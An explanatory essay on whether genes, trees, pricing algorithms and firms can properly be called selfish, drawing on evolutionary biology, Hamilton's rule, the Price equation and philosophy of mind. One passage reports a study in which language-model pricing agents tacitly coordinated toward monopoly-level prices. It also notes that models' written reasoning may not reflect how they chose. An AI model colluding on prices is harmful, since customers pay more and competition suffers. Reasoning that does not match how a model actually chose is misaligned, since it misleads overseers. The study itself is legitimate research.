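# Agency without mental states: whether optimising systems and firms can be called selfish

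## What does it mean to call something without a mind selfish?

To call a person selfish is ordinarily to criticise them for pursuing their own advantage and giving too little weight to other people's. Biologists also apply the word to genes, which have no motives, and other writers have extended that usage to algorithms, artificial intelligence (AI) systems and companies. Philosophers disagree about whether the extended usage is a harmless technical term, a helpful metaphor or a mistake. Their arguments draw on evolutionary biology, the philosophy of mind and theories of what an agent is.

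Some house mice carry a variant block of genes on chromosome 17 called the t-haplotype. A male with one copy of the variant and one ordinary copy should pass each to about half of his young, but Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* that 90 to 100 per cent inherit the variant. Its products impair the swimming of the male's sperm, but the sperm that carry it partly recover. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version. Biologists call such stretches of DNA selfish genetic elements, which Ågren and Clark (2018) define in *Selfish genetic elements* as segments that can enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers.

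A beech tree is a simpler case. It grows above its neighbours, its crown takes most of the light, and the saplings underneath grow slowly or die.

The third case is a program that sets prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) built an artificial market of four competing firms and had a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, set each firm's price. The models were told to maximise their firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention coordination, and the models could not communicate. Four copies of a cheap version of Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn above the competitive level, and four copies of Gemini captured 72 per cent. DeepSeek captured 24 per cent, and GPT captured none because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Something similar may happen in real markets. Lee cites evidence that margins at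 German petrol stations rose after both of two local competitors adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

A firm has a tank of chemical waste. It can pay a contractor to treat the waste, or it can empty the tank into a river. It empties the tank and saves the fee, and people downstream lose clean water.

Each case has an actor, to which the behaviour is attributed, and at least one recipient, whose success the behaviour changes. Measuring gains and losses also requires a currency, such as offspring, copies or money, and a baseline, which is the alternative behaviour used for comparison. The cases differ on all of these. The t-haplotype gains copies of itself, whereas the pricing program keeps nothing, since the profit goes to its owner. The firm's baseline is easy to identify because treatment was available. A beech had no such option, so a botanist would have to compare it with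 another tree that did not grow as tall.

### The everyday sense

The philosopher Mary Midgley thought biologists' use of "selfish" was misleading. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), she pointed out that the word's normal meaning is mainly about motive, not any fixed range of acts. Taking the last of the bread can be selfish, absent-minded or innocent, depending on why the person took it.

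Acting on one's own desires is not enough to make a person selfish, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others with one who pushes somebody else onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally selfish. The difference lies in what each soldier wants. Similarly, a program that raises its own score does what its builders made it to do, and it is not selfish merely because the score is "its own", whether that score counts profits or lives saved.

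Selfishness is also narrower than self-interest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of someone who wants a well-earned nap that will trouble nobody. The desire concerns only that person's benefit, but it isn't selfish. Midgley made the same point about the dictionary in a 2009 newspaper column, quoted in RE:ONLINE's *Saving Darwin from Dawkins*. She wrote that "selfish" means lacking regard for others, not prudent, and that people use it mainly as a term of abuse. Selfishness also differs from self-preservation. Someone who ducks a falling branch preserves themselves without depriving anyone else, while someone who takes most of a shared dessert is selfish even though their survival isn't at stake.

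People seem to feel the difference between receiving a benefit and choosing it over helping others. In an experiment in *Self-Interest Without Selfishness*, participants were happier when the experimenters imposed a reward on them than when they had to choose between a reward and a donation to charity. The proposed explanation is that people don't reproach themselves for failing to help when the reward is imposed.

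Disregard for others matters most when they have some claim, such as to a fair share. In *Gene-juggling* (1979), Midgley was hesitantly willing to call a social bird or mammal selfish if it constantly grabbed more than its share, but argued that the question of shares does not arise among solitary creatures. A robin that drives intruders off its territory just wants the place clear; it does not weigh their claims and decide in its own favour. *Psychological Selfishness* makes a related claim, that people perceive selfishness in one another when they detect a desire to benefit the self that disregards both what others want and what people generally expect in that situation.

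The four cases meet this test to different degrees. No convention divides sunlight among trees. Presgraves and colleagues write of a "fair (50%) share" of inheritance, but that standard is the usual genetic ratio, not an agreed rule. For the pricing program, economists have a benchmark in the competitive price, though whether sellers owe it to their customers is a further question. The firm comes closest to the everyday sense of selfishness, since laws and neighbours' expectations limit what it may put in a river. It is still uncertain whether the firm, as distinct from the people in it, has any motives.

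### Felt and functional mental states

Motives are mental states, like beliefs, pains and wishes, and philosophers characterise such states in two ways. There is something it is like to have a felt state, such as toothache. A functional state is defined by its role in guiding behaviour and need not come with any feeling. Thirst is both, since it is an unpleasant craving and also the state that a lack of water causes and that leads an animal to drink. A robot could easily have a similar functional state, caused by a low battery and leading it to recharge, but that would not settle whether it felt anything.

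Whether a program can have preferences is disputed. On a functional reading, preferring one thing to another means being reliably disposed to choose it, so a program that settles on the more profitable price round after round has a preference in a thin sense. Those who tie preference to feeling reply that no outcome matters to the program, which has only a pattern of outputs.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists broadly agree that many motives are not accessible to consciousness. It also describes experiments in which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues manipulated the brains of rats and found that an animal can be motivated to get something without liking it. So wanting does not always require awareness or pleasure. But rats and people can feel, and experiments on them cannot show that something which never feels anything could want.

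The same dispute arises over what counts as a thing's own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism sets out several accounts of self-interest. If self-interest is pleasure, a beech tree has none. If it is the satisfaction of one's desires, or of those desires that concern oneself, whether a pricing program has self-interest depends on what counts as a desire. Objective accounts identify self-interest with things that are good for someone whether or not they want them, but the usual examples, virtue and knowledge, hardly apply to a tree. Biologists avoid the question by counting offspring or copies, which requires no theory of welfare.

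### Optimisers, selection, goals and agents

An optimiser is a system or process that searches for options that score higher on some measure. The pricing programs that economists studied before language models are examples. The only information they use is the record of their own payoffs. They try out prices and move towards those with higher payoffs. In several studies that Lee reviews, the programs also reached prices above the competitive level, although economists dispute whether this was real coordination or a by-product of too little exploration.

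Selection can produce similar results without anyone searching. When things are copied, variants that leave more copies than others become more common. Nothing in a mouse compares the t-haplotype with its alternatives. People who call natural selection an optimiser are treating it as a kind of search.

In the thinnest sense, a goal is an end state that a system's behaviour tends towards under varying conditions. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees whether an open window or a frosty night has cooled it. In a richer sense, a goal is something a creature wants, which is easily confused with what its behaviour is good for. *The Mythology of Selfishness*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of the purple emperor butterfly, which feeds on dung and carrion. This is thought to replenish the males' sodium and other chemicals after mating. The butterfly's own purpose concerns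 what it wants to do, and it knows nothing of any evolutionary function. The same distinction applies to human desires. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, thirst may exist only because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread, but it is still a desire for water.

An agent is a system to which one can assign actions of its own. A person who rolls a rock downhill has acted in this sense, while a landslide that moves rocks has not. Philosophers disagree about what agency requires, and their answers range from fairly simple goal-directed behaviour to beliefs, desires and an ability to respond to reasons. Software developers use "agent" more loosely, for almost any program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Lee's description of the price-setting models as agents doesn't settle whether they are agents in the philosophical sense.

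### Three claims

Someone who calls one of the four things selfish could be making any of three claims. The first is that it is selfish by motive, which is the everyday sense of the word. The second is that it is selfish by effect, meaning that its behaviour raises its own success while lowering another's. This is roughly how the biologist Richard Dawkins defined the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The third is only that it is useful to describe the thing as if it had selfish motives, a habit that some philosophers of biology call agential thinking.

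*In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) separates the subjective sense of "selfish" from the behaviouristic sense. Dawkins remarked that a writer who spoke of a selfish elephant would have to state repeatedly which sense was meant, because a good case might be made that elephants feel something akin to human selfishness. He thought no sensible case could be made that genes do.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. To support a claim about motive, an investigator has to find out what is guiding the behaviour. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues did this for people who help those they feel empathy for. Such people might be helping for the other person's sake, or only to end their own distress at the sight. Batson gave some of them an easy way to escape the distress without helping. Anyone who only wanted relief should have taken it, but helping did not fall. The Stanford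 Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that participants may not have believed that leaving would end their distress, but also reports a later experiment on this point that favoured Batson.

Evidence of aims is harder to find in programs. Each of Lee's models wrote a short plan and a short lesson every round. Lee declined to treat these notes as evidence of how the models chose their actions, since other researchers have shown that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its action.

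We can test a claim about effects by measuring them, without looking inside the actor. Geneticists can count how many of a male mouse's young inherit the t-haplotype. In Lee's market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Moving from the first to the second raises each firm's profit from about 0.08 to 0.20, and raises the share of potential customers who buy nothing from under 2 per cent to nearly 24 per cent. But these measurements don't determine whose losses count. Suppose three firms hold the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50. Its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. The program that keeps its price high looks selfish if the recipients are customers, but the one that undercuts looks selfish if they are rival firms.

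Whether a description is useful depends on how well it helps people explain or predict. Biologists, for example, want to know why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. They can picture a gene that "wants" more copies of itself and so causes its carrier to help relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. Or they can leave out wants and count each organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes the two approaches as mathematically equivalent and adds that most people find the gene's version easier to think with. That is a good reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that genes want anything, and the same entry says explicitly that genes do not literally "try" to do anything.

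Motives and biological effects can vary independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, notes that an act meant to help another person may not change how many offspring that person has, and that a purely self-interested act may greatly increase that number. A gene can spread by making its carriers care about their children for the children's own sake. Writers, including Dawkins, have nevertheless confused claims about effects with claims about motives. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins presents the selfishness of genes as a metaphor, but he also urges readers to teach generosity "because we are born selfish", which is a statement about people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked readers in a later edition to ignore such sentences.

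## How can selfishness be defined by effects alone?

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins calls an entity altruistic if it behaves in a way that increases the welfare of another such entity at the expense of its own. Selfish behaviour has the opposite effect. He defines welfare as chances of survival and counts even small changes in them. He says he is not concerned with the psychology of motives. By this definition, a beech is selfish if its height improves its own chances of survival and reduces those of the saplings beneath it.

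Biologists who study social behaviour usually also define selfishness by its effects, but they count offspring instead of survival. Survival and reproduction often go together, since a dead animal has no more young, but they can conflict. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer, but it would leave no descendants, and any inherited tendency to stay would disappear with it. Biologists call an animal's success in leaving offspring its fitness.

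### Four kinds of social behaviour

The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, sorted behaviour by whether the individual and its neighbours each gain or lose. He named only two of the four combinations, altruistic and selfish behaviour. He later used "spite" for behaviour that harms both. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, suggested "mutual benefit" for behaviour that helps both, because biologists were already using "cooperation" and "mutualism" for several things.

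| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

An animal that joins a herd lowers the risk from predators for itself and the others, which is mutual benefit. A beech that gains at its neighbours' expense is selfish. Krupp's *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)* uses the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to illustrate the two cases in which the actor harms itself. The bacterium releases molecules that gather iron, which help neighbouring cells, and toxins, which harm them. If releasing each product leaves the cell with fewer offspring, releasing the iron-gathering molecules is altruism and releasing the toxins is spite.

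Like the everyday word, the table leaves out harmless self-interest. West and colleagues count a behaviour as social only if it affects both the actor and somebody else, so an animal that eats food nobody else could have reached is not selfish. But the table does count accidental harms as selfish when they benefit the actor. West and colleagues reserve "cooperative" for behaviour that persists at least partly because it benefits the recipient, so they would not call an elephant cooperative just because dung beetles use its dung. Their definition of selfishness has no matching condition. An elephant that took a short cut through the beetles' nests would be selfish by effect, even if the harm to the beetles had nothing to do with why elephants take short cuts.

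### Why biologists count effects over a lifetime

Whether an act's effects make it selfish can depend on the period we consider. A vampire bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days. Bats that have fed often regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and they are more likely to feed those that have recently fed them. The donor loses part of a meal that night, but it may gain over its lifetime if the bat it saved later saves it. A bat that refuses to share is selfish if we count only that night's effects. If the others then refuse to feed it and it starves, both bats have lost, and the refusal was spite when judged over a lifetime.

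West and colleagues use the lifetime count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism explains the advantage of doing so. A behaviour that reduces an animal's offspring now but increases them later can spread among unrelated animals, because those that do it have more young overall. If a behaviour lowers the actor's lifetime total, its spread needs another explanation, usually that its benefits tend to reach others with the same genes. A short-term count would class both behaviours as altruistic. Because they use the lifetime count, West and colleagues think "reciprocal altruism", the established term for exchanges of favours like the bats', is a misnomer.

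The disadvantage is that lifetime success is hard to estimate. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, points out that social vertebrates that help to raise their siblings can usually breed later themselves. A researcher who watches them for one season can't easily tell whether they have given up offspring or only postponed them.

### Actor, recipient, currency and baseline

Before putting a behaviour in the table, a researcher has to decide whose behaviour it is, whom it affects, what to count and what to compare it with, and each decision can change how the behaviour is classified.

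When a warbler feeds a cuckoo chick in its nest, the label depends on which bird counts as the actor. If it is the warbler, the feeding is altruism, because the cuckoo gets food that the warbler's own young could have had. If it is the cuckoo, its begging is selfish, because it gains a meal and leaves less for the warbler's young. Foster discusses a similar problem among animals that force others to help them. He argues that where force fully explains the help, the evolved behaviour is the enforcer's, and the help should probably not count as altruism. Choosing the actor may also bring back the assumptions that the definition is supposed to avoid, since *What, If Anything, Is Biological Altruism?* questions whether the biologists' concept is as free of intentions as its official definition suggests.

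Krupp shows that the label depends on who counts as the recipient. Suppose an island has room for a fixed number of birds. One bird gives up a chick of its own, which enables a neighbour to raise three more. The two additional chicks take the places of two chicks from other families. The helper is altruistic towards its neighbour and spiteful towards the other families. If everybody on the island counts as the recipient, including the helper, the gains and losses add up to zero and none of the four labels applies.

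Krupp proposes classifying the behaviour by its effects on the participants in the interaction, here the helper and its neighbour, because the effects on them are stronger and the behaviour has evolved to fit the neighbour's responses rather than those of the distant families. This is a good reason if the aim is to discover what a behaviour is for, but someone who wants to know whom it harms has no reason to leave out the displaced chicks.

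The same behaviour can count as a loss or a gain, depending on what is measured. A worker wasp that lays no eggs and helps her mother raise more daughters loses out if we count her own offspring, but she may gain if we count copies of her genes, since her sisters carry many of the same ones.

The baseline for measuring an effect is easy to overlook because it is something that did not happen. Foster imagines a prairie dog that helps to dig its colony's tunnels. The tunnels double every member's reproduction, but the digger has 10 per cent fewer young than a member that doesn't dig. If an animal without tunnels has 10 young, the digger has 18 and the non-digger 20. The digger therefore has 8 more young than it would without tunnels, but 2 fewer than the non-digger. Neither figure measures the effect of its own digging, because the others might have built nearly the same tunnels without it.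 To isolate that effect, Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, start from the average behaviour in the population and ask what changes when only the actor departs from it.

### Hamilton's rule

The worker wasp raises the question of how a tendency to give up offspring can spread. In its simplest form, Hamilton's answer is that it spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor gives up and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has. Their relatedness, *r*, is the chance that they share a particular gene because both inherited a copy from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

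Suppose a bird gives up two chicks so that her full sister can raise five more. Her sister's five chicks count for half, or 2.5, which is more than two, so the tendency to help spreads. If she helps a half-sister instead, the five chicks count for only 1.25 and the tendency dies out. The bird is altruistic in both cases, because she has two fewer chicks of her own. Hamilton wrote that in a world that followed his model, nobody would sacrifice their life for one other person, but everyone would do so to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

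By the same calculation, relatedness limits selfishness. A tendency to take food from a full sibling spreads only if the taker gains more than half of what the sibling loses. Suppose a nestling gains one future offspring by taking food that would have given its nestmate three. Between full siblings the loss counts as 1.5 offspring, so the tendency disappears. Between half-siblings it counts as 0.75, so the tendency spreads. Between unrelated nestmates any gain is enough for the tendency to spread, however much the other loses.

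Hamilton showed that animals in his model tend to behave as if they were trying to maximise a quantity he called inclusive fitness. This is the number of offspring an animal would have without its neighbours' help or harm, plus its effects on each neighbour's offspring multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour.

Removing the neighbours' effects prevents double counting. Suppose that full sisters help one another, and a biologist credits each sister with both the help she gives and the help she receives. Helping would then seem to spread whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but it spreads only when half of *b* is greater than *c*.

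Biologists still disagree about how many of the neighbours' effects to remove when calculating an individual's inclusive fitness. Fromhage and colleagues argued that a termite queen cannot reproduce without workers, so if the workers get the credit for all her offspring, her inclusive fitness is zero. Wild and West reply that biologists should remove only the effects of neighbours who differ from the population average. They consider what would happen if the queen swapped roles with a worker. She would lose all her offspring and gain an equal number of the worker's, which count for only half as much if the two are full sisters. So she does better as a queen, as one would expect.

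According to van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, biologists agree that the rule works when the effects of each individual's behaviour simply add up. Often they don't, as when two animals hunting together catch prey that neither could catch alone, so that the benefit of one animal's effort depends on what the other does. Van Veelen's general version adds terms for such cases. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that nobody can measure *b* and *c* directly, because an animal's reproductive success depends on countless unknown events. Researchers estimate them statistically instead. A definition by effects means a biologist doesn't have to read an animal's mind, but the biologist still has to model and estimate the effects.

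### Which gains make a choice selfish?

The biologist David Sloan Wilson compared definitions based on effects with everyday ones in *On the Relationship Between Evolutionary and Psychological Definitions of Altruism and Selfishness* (1992). He discussed an example from another biologist, Leonard Nunney, in which a person can either take 10 dollars, or take 10 million dollars and let a neighbour have 6 million of it.

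Suppose a person can take 10 million dollars, of which 6 million goes to a neighbour, or take 10 dollars and keep it all. Most people would take the 10 million because they would keep 4 million of it, not out of kindness. That choice is self-interested if we count absolute gains. If we count gains relative to the neighbour, it is altruistic, because it leaves the person 2 million behind, and taking the 10 dollars is selfish, because it leaves the person 10 dollars ahead.

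To count inclusive fitness, we add the neighbour's share, multiplied by relatedness, to the chooser's own. The second option is then worth 4 million dollars if the neighbour is a stranger and 7 million if she is a full sister. Some writers call anything that raises inclusive fitness selfish, and they would agree with the absolute count here. They would disagree if the whole 10 million went to the sister. The chooser would then be 10 dollars worse off than with the first option, so the gift would be altruistic on the absolute count. But these writers would call it selfish, because half of the sister's money counts towards the chooser's inclusive fitness, for a net gain of nearly 5 million dollars.

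In the fourfold table, neither of Nunney's options is selfish. Taking the 10 million makes both people richer than they would otherwise be, so it is mutual benefit. Taking the 10 dollars costs the chooser nearly 4 million and the neighbour 6 million, so it is spite. People who call the first choice selfish use the word to mean "good for the chooser", whether or not anyone else loses.

Wilson compared an animal's gains with its neighbours', even when the animal was better off in absolute terms, because those that don't contribute do better than those that do in any group containing both. He argued that contributors can therefore become more common only because groups with many of them outdo groups with few. His critics, including West and colleagues, answer that a gene spreads if its carriers do better than the average of the whole breeding population, whoever their neighbours are.

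West and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with pairs of animals. A contributor spends one unit to produce three, which the pair shares equally. If its partner contributes nothing, the contributor gains 0.5 and the partner gains 1.5. Both sides accept these numbers, but Wilson calls the contribution altruistic because the contributor gains less than its partner. West and colleagues call it mutually beneficial because the contributor would have gained nothing if it had also done nothing. *What is altruism?* traces other disagreements among biologists to similar choices about who receives the benefit and how to assess the cost.

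### When a selfish person would choose to be an altruist

Wilson also described a case in which someone who cares only about money would choose to be an altruist. The population lives in two groups. The average altruist receives $2.40 and the average selfish individual $1.60.

These figures arise if, for example, each altruist pays 1 dollar to provide 5 dollars, which everyone in its group shares equally. Suppose the two groups are large and equal in size, and altruists make up 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. Everyone in the first group receives 4 dollars, and everyone in the second receives 1 dollar. Each altruist's net gain is 1 dollar less than this because of the dollar it paid.

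| | Group with 80% altruists | Group with 20% altruists | Average for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | $3 | $0 | $2.40 |
| **Selfish** | $4 | $1 | $1.60 |

In each group the selfish individuals are a dollar ahead of the altruists. But four out of five altruists live in the richer group, and four out of five selfish individuals live in the poorer one. A person who wanted only to make as much money as possible would therefore choose to be an altruist if they had to choose without knowing which group they would be in.

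This depends on altruists living mostly with other altruists. If each group were half altruists, the altruists would get 1.50 dollars and the selfish members 2.50. Anyone who could change type without leaving their group would also do better by becoming selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same result for animals that interact in pairs. If they meet at random, the selfish type always does better, and altruists can do better only if they meet one another more often than they would by chance.

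Wilson's first conclusion was that a selfish motive can lead to behaviour that is unselfish by effect, and vice versa. The chooser in the two-group case has a selfish motive for an act that costs them a dollar and benefits their group. A mother who gives her child the last of a village's grain out of love is selfish by effect if another family's child starves as a result.

Second, definitions based on effects remain intuitive because they use motives as a metaphor. A biologist who calls a trait selfish is comparing the result of natural selection with the decision a selfish person would make. Readers of Nunney's example likewise judge the two options by imagining who would take them.

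The metaphor does not settle which gains to count, however, because the imagined selfish chooser could want different things. The absolute count corresponds to someone who wants as much money as possible, and the relative count to someone who wants more than their neighbour has. Inclusive fitness corresponds to someone who values a sister's gains half as much as their own. Few people would call that last person selfish, although biologists sometimes use the word for behaviour that raises inclusive fitness.

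## What makes a gene selfish, and is its carrier then selfish too?

Natural selection works without anyone choosing. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's account of it to three conditions. The members of a population differ (variation), some variants survive or reproduce better than others (differential fitness), and offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity).

Suppose half the beeches in a wood grow fast and half grow slowly, and the fast growers leave three surviving offspring for every two from the slow growers. If offspring grow as their parents did, 60 per cent of the next generation will grow fast, and 69 per cent of the one after. If a tree's growth rate doesn't depend on its parents', the proportion stays at half, however many offspring the fast growers leave.

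Lewontin's 1970 wording required parents to pass on fitness itself. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and their offspring are tall, the population becomes taller even if height has no effect on reproduction after that. Lewontin's later versions required only that offspring inherit the trait.

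The conditions don't specify how offspring come to resemble their parents, so the inheritance can be cultural rather than genetic. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total.

Selection does not need living things. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants. With a substance that interferes with copying present, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant variant took 2.0. At those rates, if the ingredients lasted, one ordinary molecule would become about a thousand in 41 minutes, while one resistant molecule would become about 1.5 million.

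### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in his forties, wanted a definition that would cover every kind of selection. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, which he wrote in about 1971, asked for one that was "physical rather than psychological", leaving out preferences and decisions. His equation is

*Δz̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w Δz*)

The Price equation compares an earlier collection of things with a later one that derives from it. Here *z* is any measurable feature, *z̄* is its average, and *Δz̄* is the change in that average. The fitness of an earlier thing, *w*, is its contribution to the later collection relative to the average contribution. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection, and is positive if things with more of the feature tend to contribute more. *Δz* is the difference in the feature between a thing and whatever derives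 from it. E(*w Δz*) is the fitness-weighted average of these differences, and measures change during transmission.

Price illustrated the idea with flasks. Suppose two flasks hold equal amounts of salt solution, one with 10 grams of salt per litre and the other with 20, so the average is 15. Someone pours a little of the weak solution into one beaker and three times as much of the strong solution into another. The flasks' fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the average concentration in the beakers is 17.5. The covariance is 2.5, which accounts for the whole change. If some salt then crystallises and both concentrations fall by 2.5, the transmission term is −2.5 and the average returns to 15.

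The same cancellation can occur in a population that meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which richer people have more children, and their children tend to be richer than other people's, but children tend to be poorer than their own parents. The drop from parent to child can exactly offset the effect of richer people having more children, leaving average wealth unchanged.

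The equation doesn't refer to genes, organisms or minds. The calculation is the same whether somebody preferred the strong solution or the flasks tipped over by accident. Price applied his definition to crystals, companies and the pictures that Mussorgsky turned into music. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, adds the abundance of a chemical in different galaxies.

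The equation is so general because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Van Veelen and colleagues therefore compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. The equation defines selection, though it does not predict what will evolve. Gardner's reply is a good defence of the equation as a definition, but that definition is too broad to identify what is selfish, since the strong salt solution increased its share at the weak one's expense and nobody would call it selfish.

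### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins's definition by effects applies to organisms as well as genes. He nevertheless thought that selfishness at the level of genes best explained an organism's behaviour, whether selfish or altruistic. The reason, as *In Defence of Selfish Genes* explains, is that bodies die and only their genes survive, as copies. Sexual reproduction also breaks up each individual's combination of genes, but a short stretch of DNA can pass through many generations intact. Dawkins called things that persist in this way replicators, and the organisms that carry them vehicles.

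Dawkins counted any piece of chromosome as a gene if it could last for enough generations for selection to act on it. Such a piece can be large. The mouse's t-haplotype contains many genes in the usual sense, but they rarely separate, so for this purpose it is one replicator.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that selection cannot "see" genes and has to act on bodies. Dawkins agreed that genes succeed through their effects on bodies, which he said was why most of his book was about bodies. The philosopher David Hull gave the two roles separate names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, he used "interactor" for whatever interacts with the environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. An organism is usually the interactor, and its genes are the replicators.

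In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich explain why biologists started with selfish replicators, such as genes, rather than selfish interactors, such as organisms. Biologists were looking for something that lasts long enough for us to picture it as striving to perpetuate itself, and an organism lasts only one generation.

Biologists also need a way to decide which effects belong to a gene, since thousands of genes contribute to any behaviour. Dawkins compared genes to the words of a cake recipe. If a baker changes one word and all the cakes come out differently, that word explains the difference, even though no crumb of the cake corresponds to it. Similarly, a gene "for" maternal care is one whose carriers look after their young more than carriers of an alternative version do. The alternative version is both the baseline and the recipient, because it becomes less common as the first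 version spreads.

### Two uses of "selfish gene"

In Dawkins's broad use, every gene that selection has favoured is selfish, so calling a gene selfish adds little to saying that it spread by selection. The shares of a gene's different versions in a population add up to 100 per cent, so when one version's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks. A gene that sharpens an animal's eyesight is therefore selfish even if it benefits every animal that carries it.

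Whether a gene counts as selfish can depend on whether we count its copies or its share of the population. Frank describes the Medea gene of the flour beetle. When a mother carries one copy, the offspring that don't inherit it die. If their deaths leave more food, so that more of their siblings survive, Medea gains copies and Frank calls it selfish. If no extra siblings survive, Medea gains no copies, but its share still rises because there are fewer copies of the alternative. Frank calls that spite, though someone who counted only shares would call both outcomes selfish.

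The narrow use comes from two papers, published together in *Nature* in 1980, on why many organisms have far more DNA than they seem to need. Some salamanders have about 20 times as much DNA as humans. In *Selfish DNA*, Orgel and Crick (1980) proposed that much of the excess consists of sequences that make extra copies of themselves within the genome and contribute nothing specific to the organism. They compared such a sequence to a fairly harmless parasite.

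Doolittle and Sapienza independently reached a similar view in *Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution* (1980). In a passage reprinted in The Finch and Pea's *Quote of the day* (2012), they argue that the only pressure acting directly on DNA is the pressure to survive within cells. If a mutation helps a sequence survive there without affecting the organism, the sequence can persist without benefiting its carrier.

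One such sequence can do its carrier very little harm. Orgel and Crick considered a useless stretch of 1,000 DNA letters in a genome of a billion. If the organism's disadvantage is proportional to the extra length, it is one in a million, and selection among organisms would take several million generations to remove the stretch. The harm becomes serious only when useless DNA accumulates in large amounts.

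Later that year Orgel, Crick and Sapienza, in *Selfish DNA*, suggested a test for the narrow use: a repeated sequence is selfish if it is common mainly because it spreads efficiently within genomes, rather than because its carriers reproduce well. They also offered "parasitic DNA" as a substitute, because many people disliked "selfish". *Inteins, introns, and homing endonucleases* prefers "parasitic" because all genes are selfish in Dawkins's sense.

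The stricter version of the narrow use requires harm. *Genes in conflict* (Burt and Trivers, 2006) describes selfish genetic elements as stretches of DNA that advance their own replication at the expense of the larger organism. Other definitions include harmless elements. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) says that such elements bias their own transmission, "often" harming the host. If the carrier is the recipient, an element is selfish by effect only when it harms the carrier.

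### How a gene can spread while harming its carriers

Every offspring has two parents, so in a population of constant size each individual has two offspring on average. A carrier of one copy of an ordinary rare gene passes it to half of them on average. The expected number of copies in the next generation is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the gene's frequency is not expected to change.

Now suppose a rare gene reaches 95 per cent of a carrier's offspring, but carriers of both sexes have 20 per cent fewer offspring than other individuals. Each copy then leaves

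2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.52

copies in the next generation. The gene becomes 52 per cent more common per generation, and would be about 66 times as common after ten generations if this rate continued. In fact the rate falls as the gene becomes common, because more carriers have two copies and so have no alternative version to displace. While the gene is rare, it would spread even if its carriers lost 47 per cent of their offspring.

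The Price equation separates the harm to carriers from the gene's gain through biased transmission. If we treat organisms as the units that reproduce, selection alone reduces the gene's frequency by 20 per cent, because carriers have fewer offspring. Biased transmission adds 72 per cent, for a net rise of 52 per cent. If we treat gene copies as the units, selection accounts for the whole 52 per cent. Both calculations describe the same events, but only the first shows that the carriers are worse off.

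In house mice the bias occurs only in males. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when males with one copy of the t-haplotype mated with ordinary females, 89.7 per cent of 175 offspring inherited it. When females with one copy mated with ordinary males, 51.8 per cent of 203 offspring did, which is not distinguishable from half. Averaged over the two sexes, a rare t-haplotype would become about 1.4 times as common each generation if carriers had as many offspring as other mice. It would spread unless carriers lost more than 28 per cent of their offspring.

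Male carriers may bear some of that harm through damaged sperm. *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive* notes that disabling sperm usually lowers a male's fertility, especially when his sperm must compete with another male's. The harm is greater when two carriers mate. The father passes the t-haplotype to about 90 per cent of the embryos and the mother to half, so about 45 per cent should receive two copies. Two copies of this version of the haplotype are lethal, and none of the 109 pups from such matings in the experiment had them.

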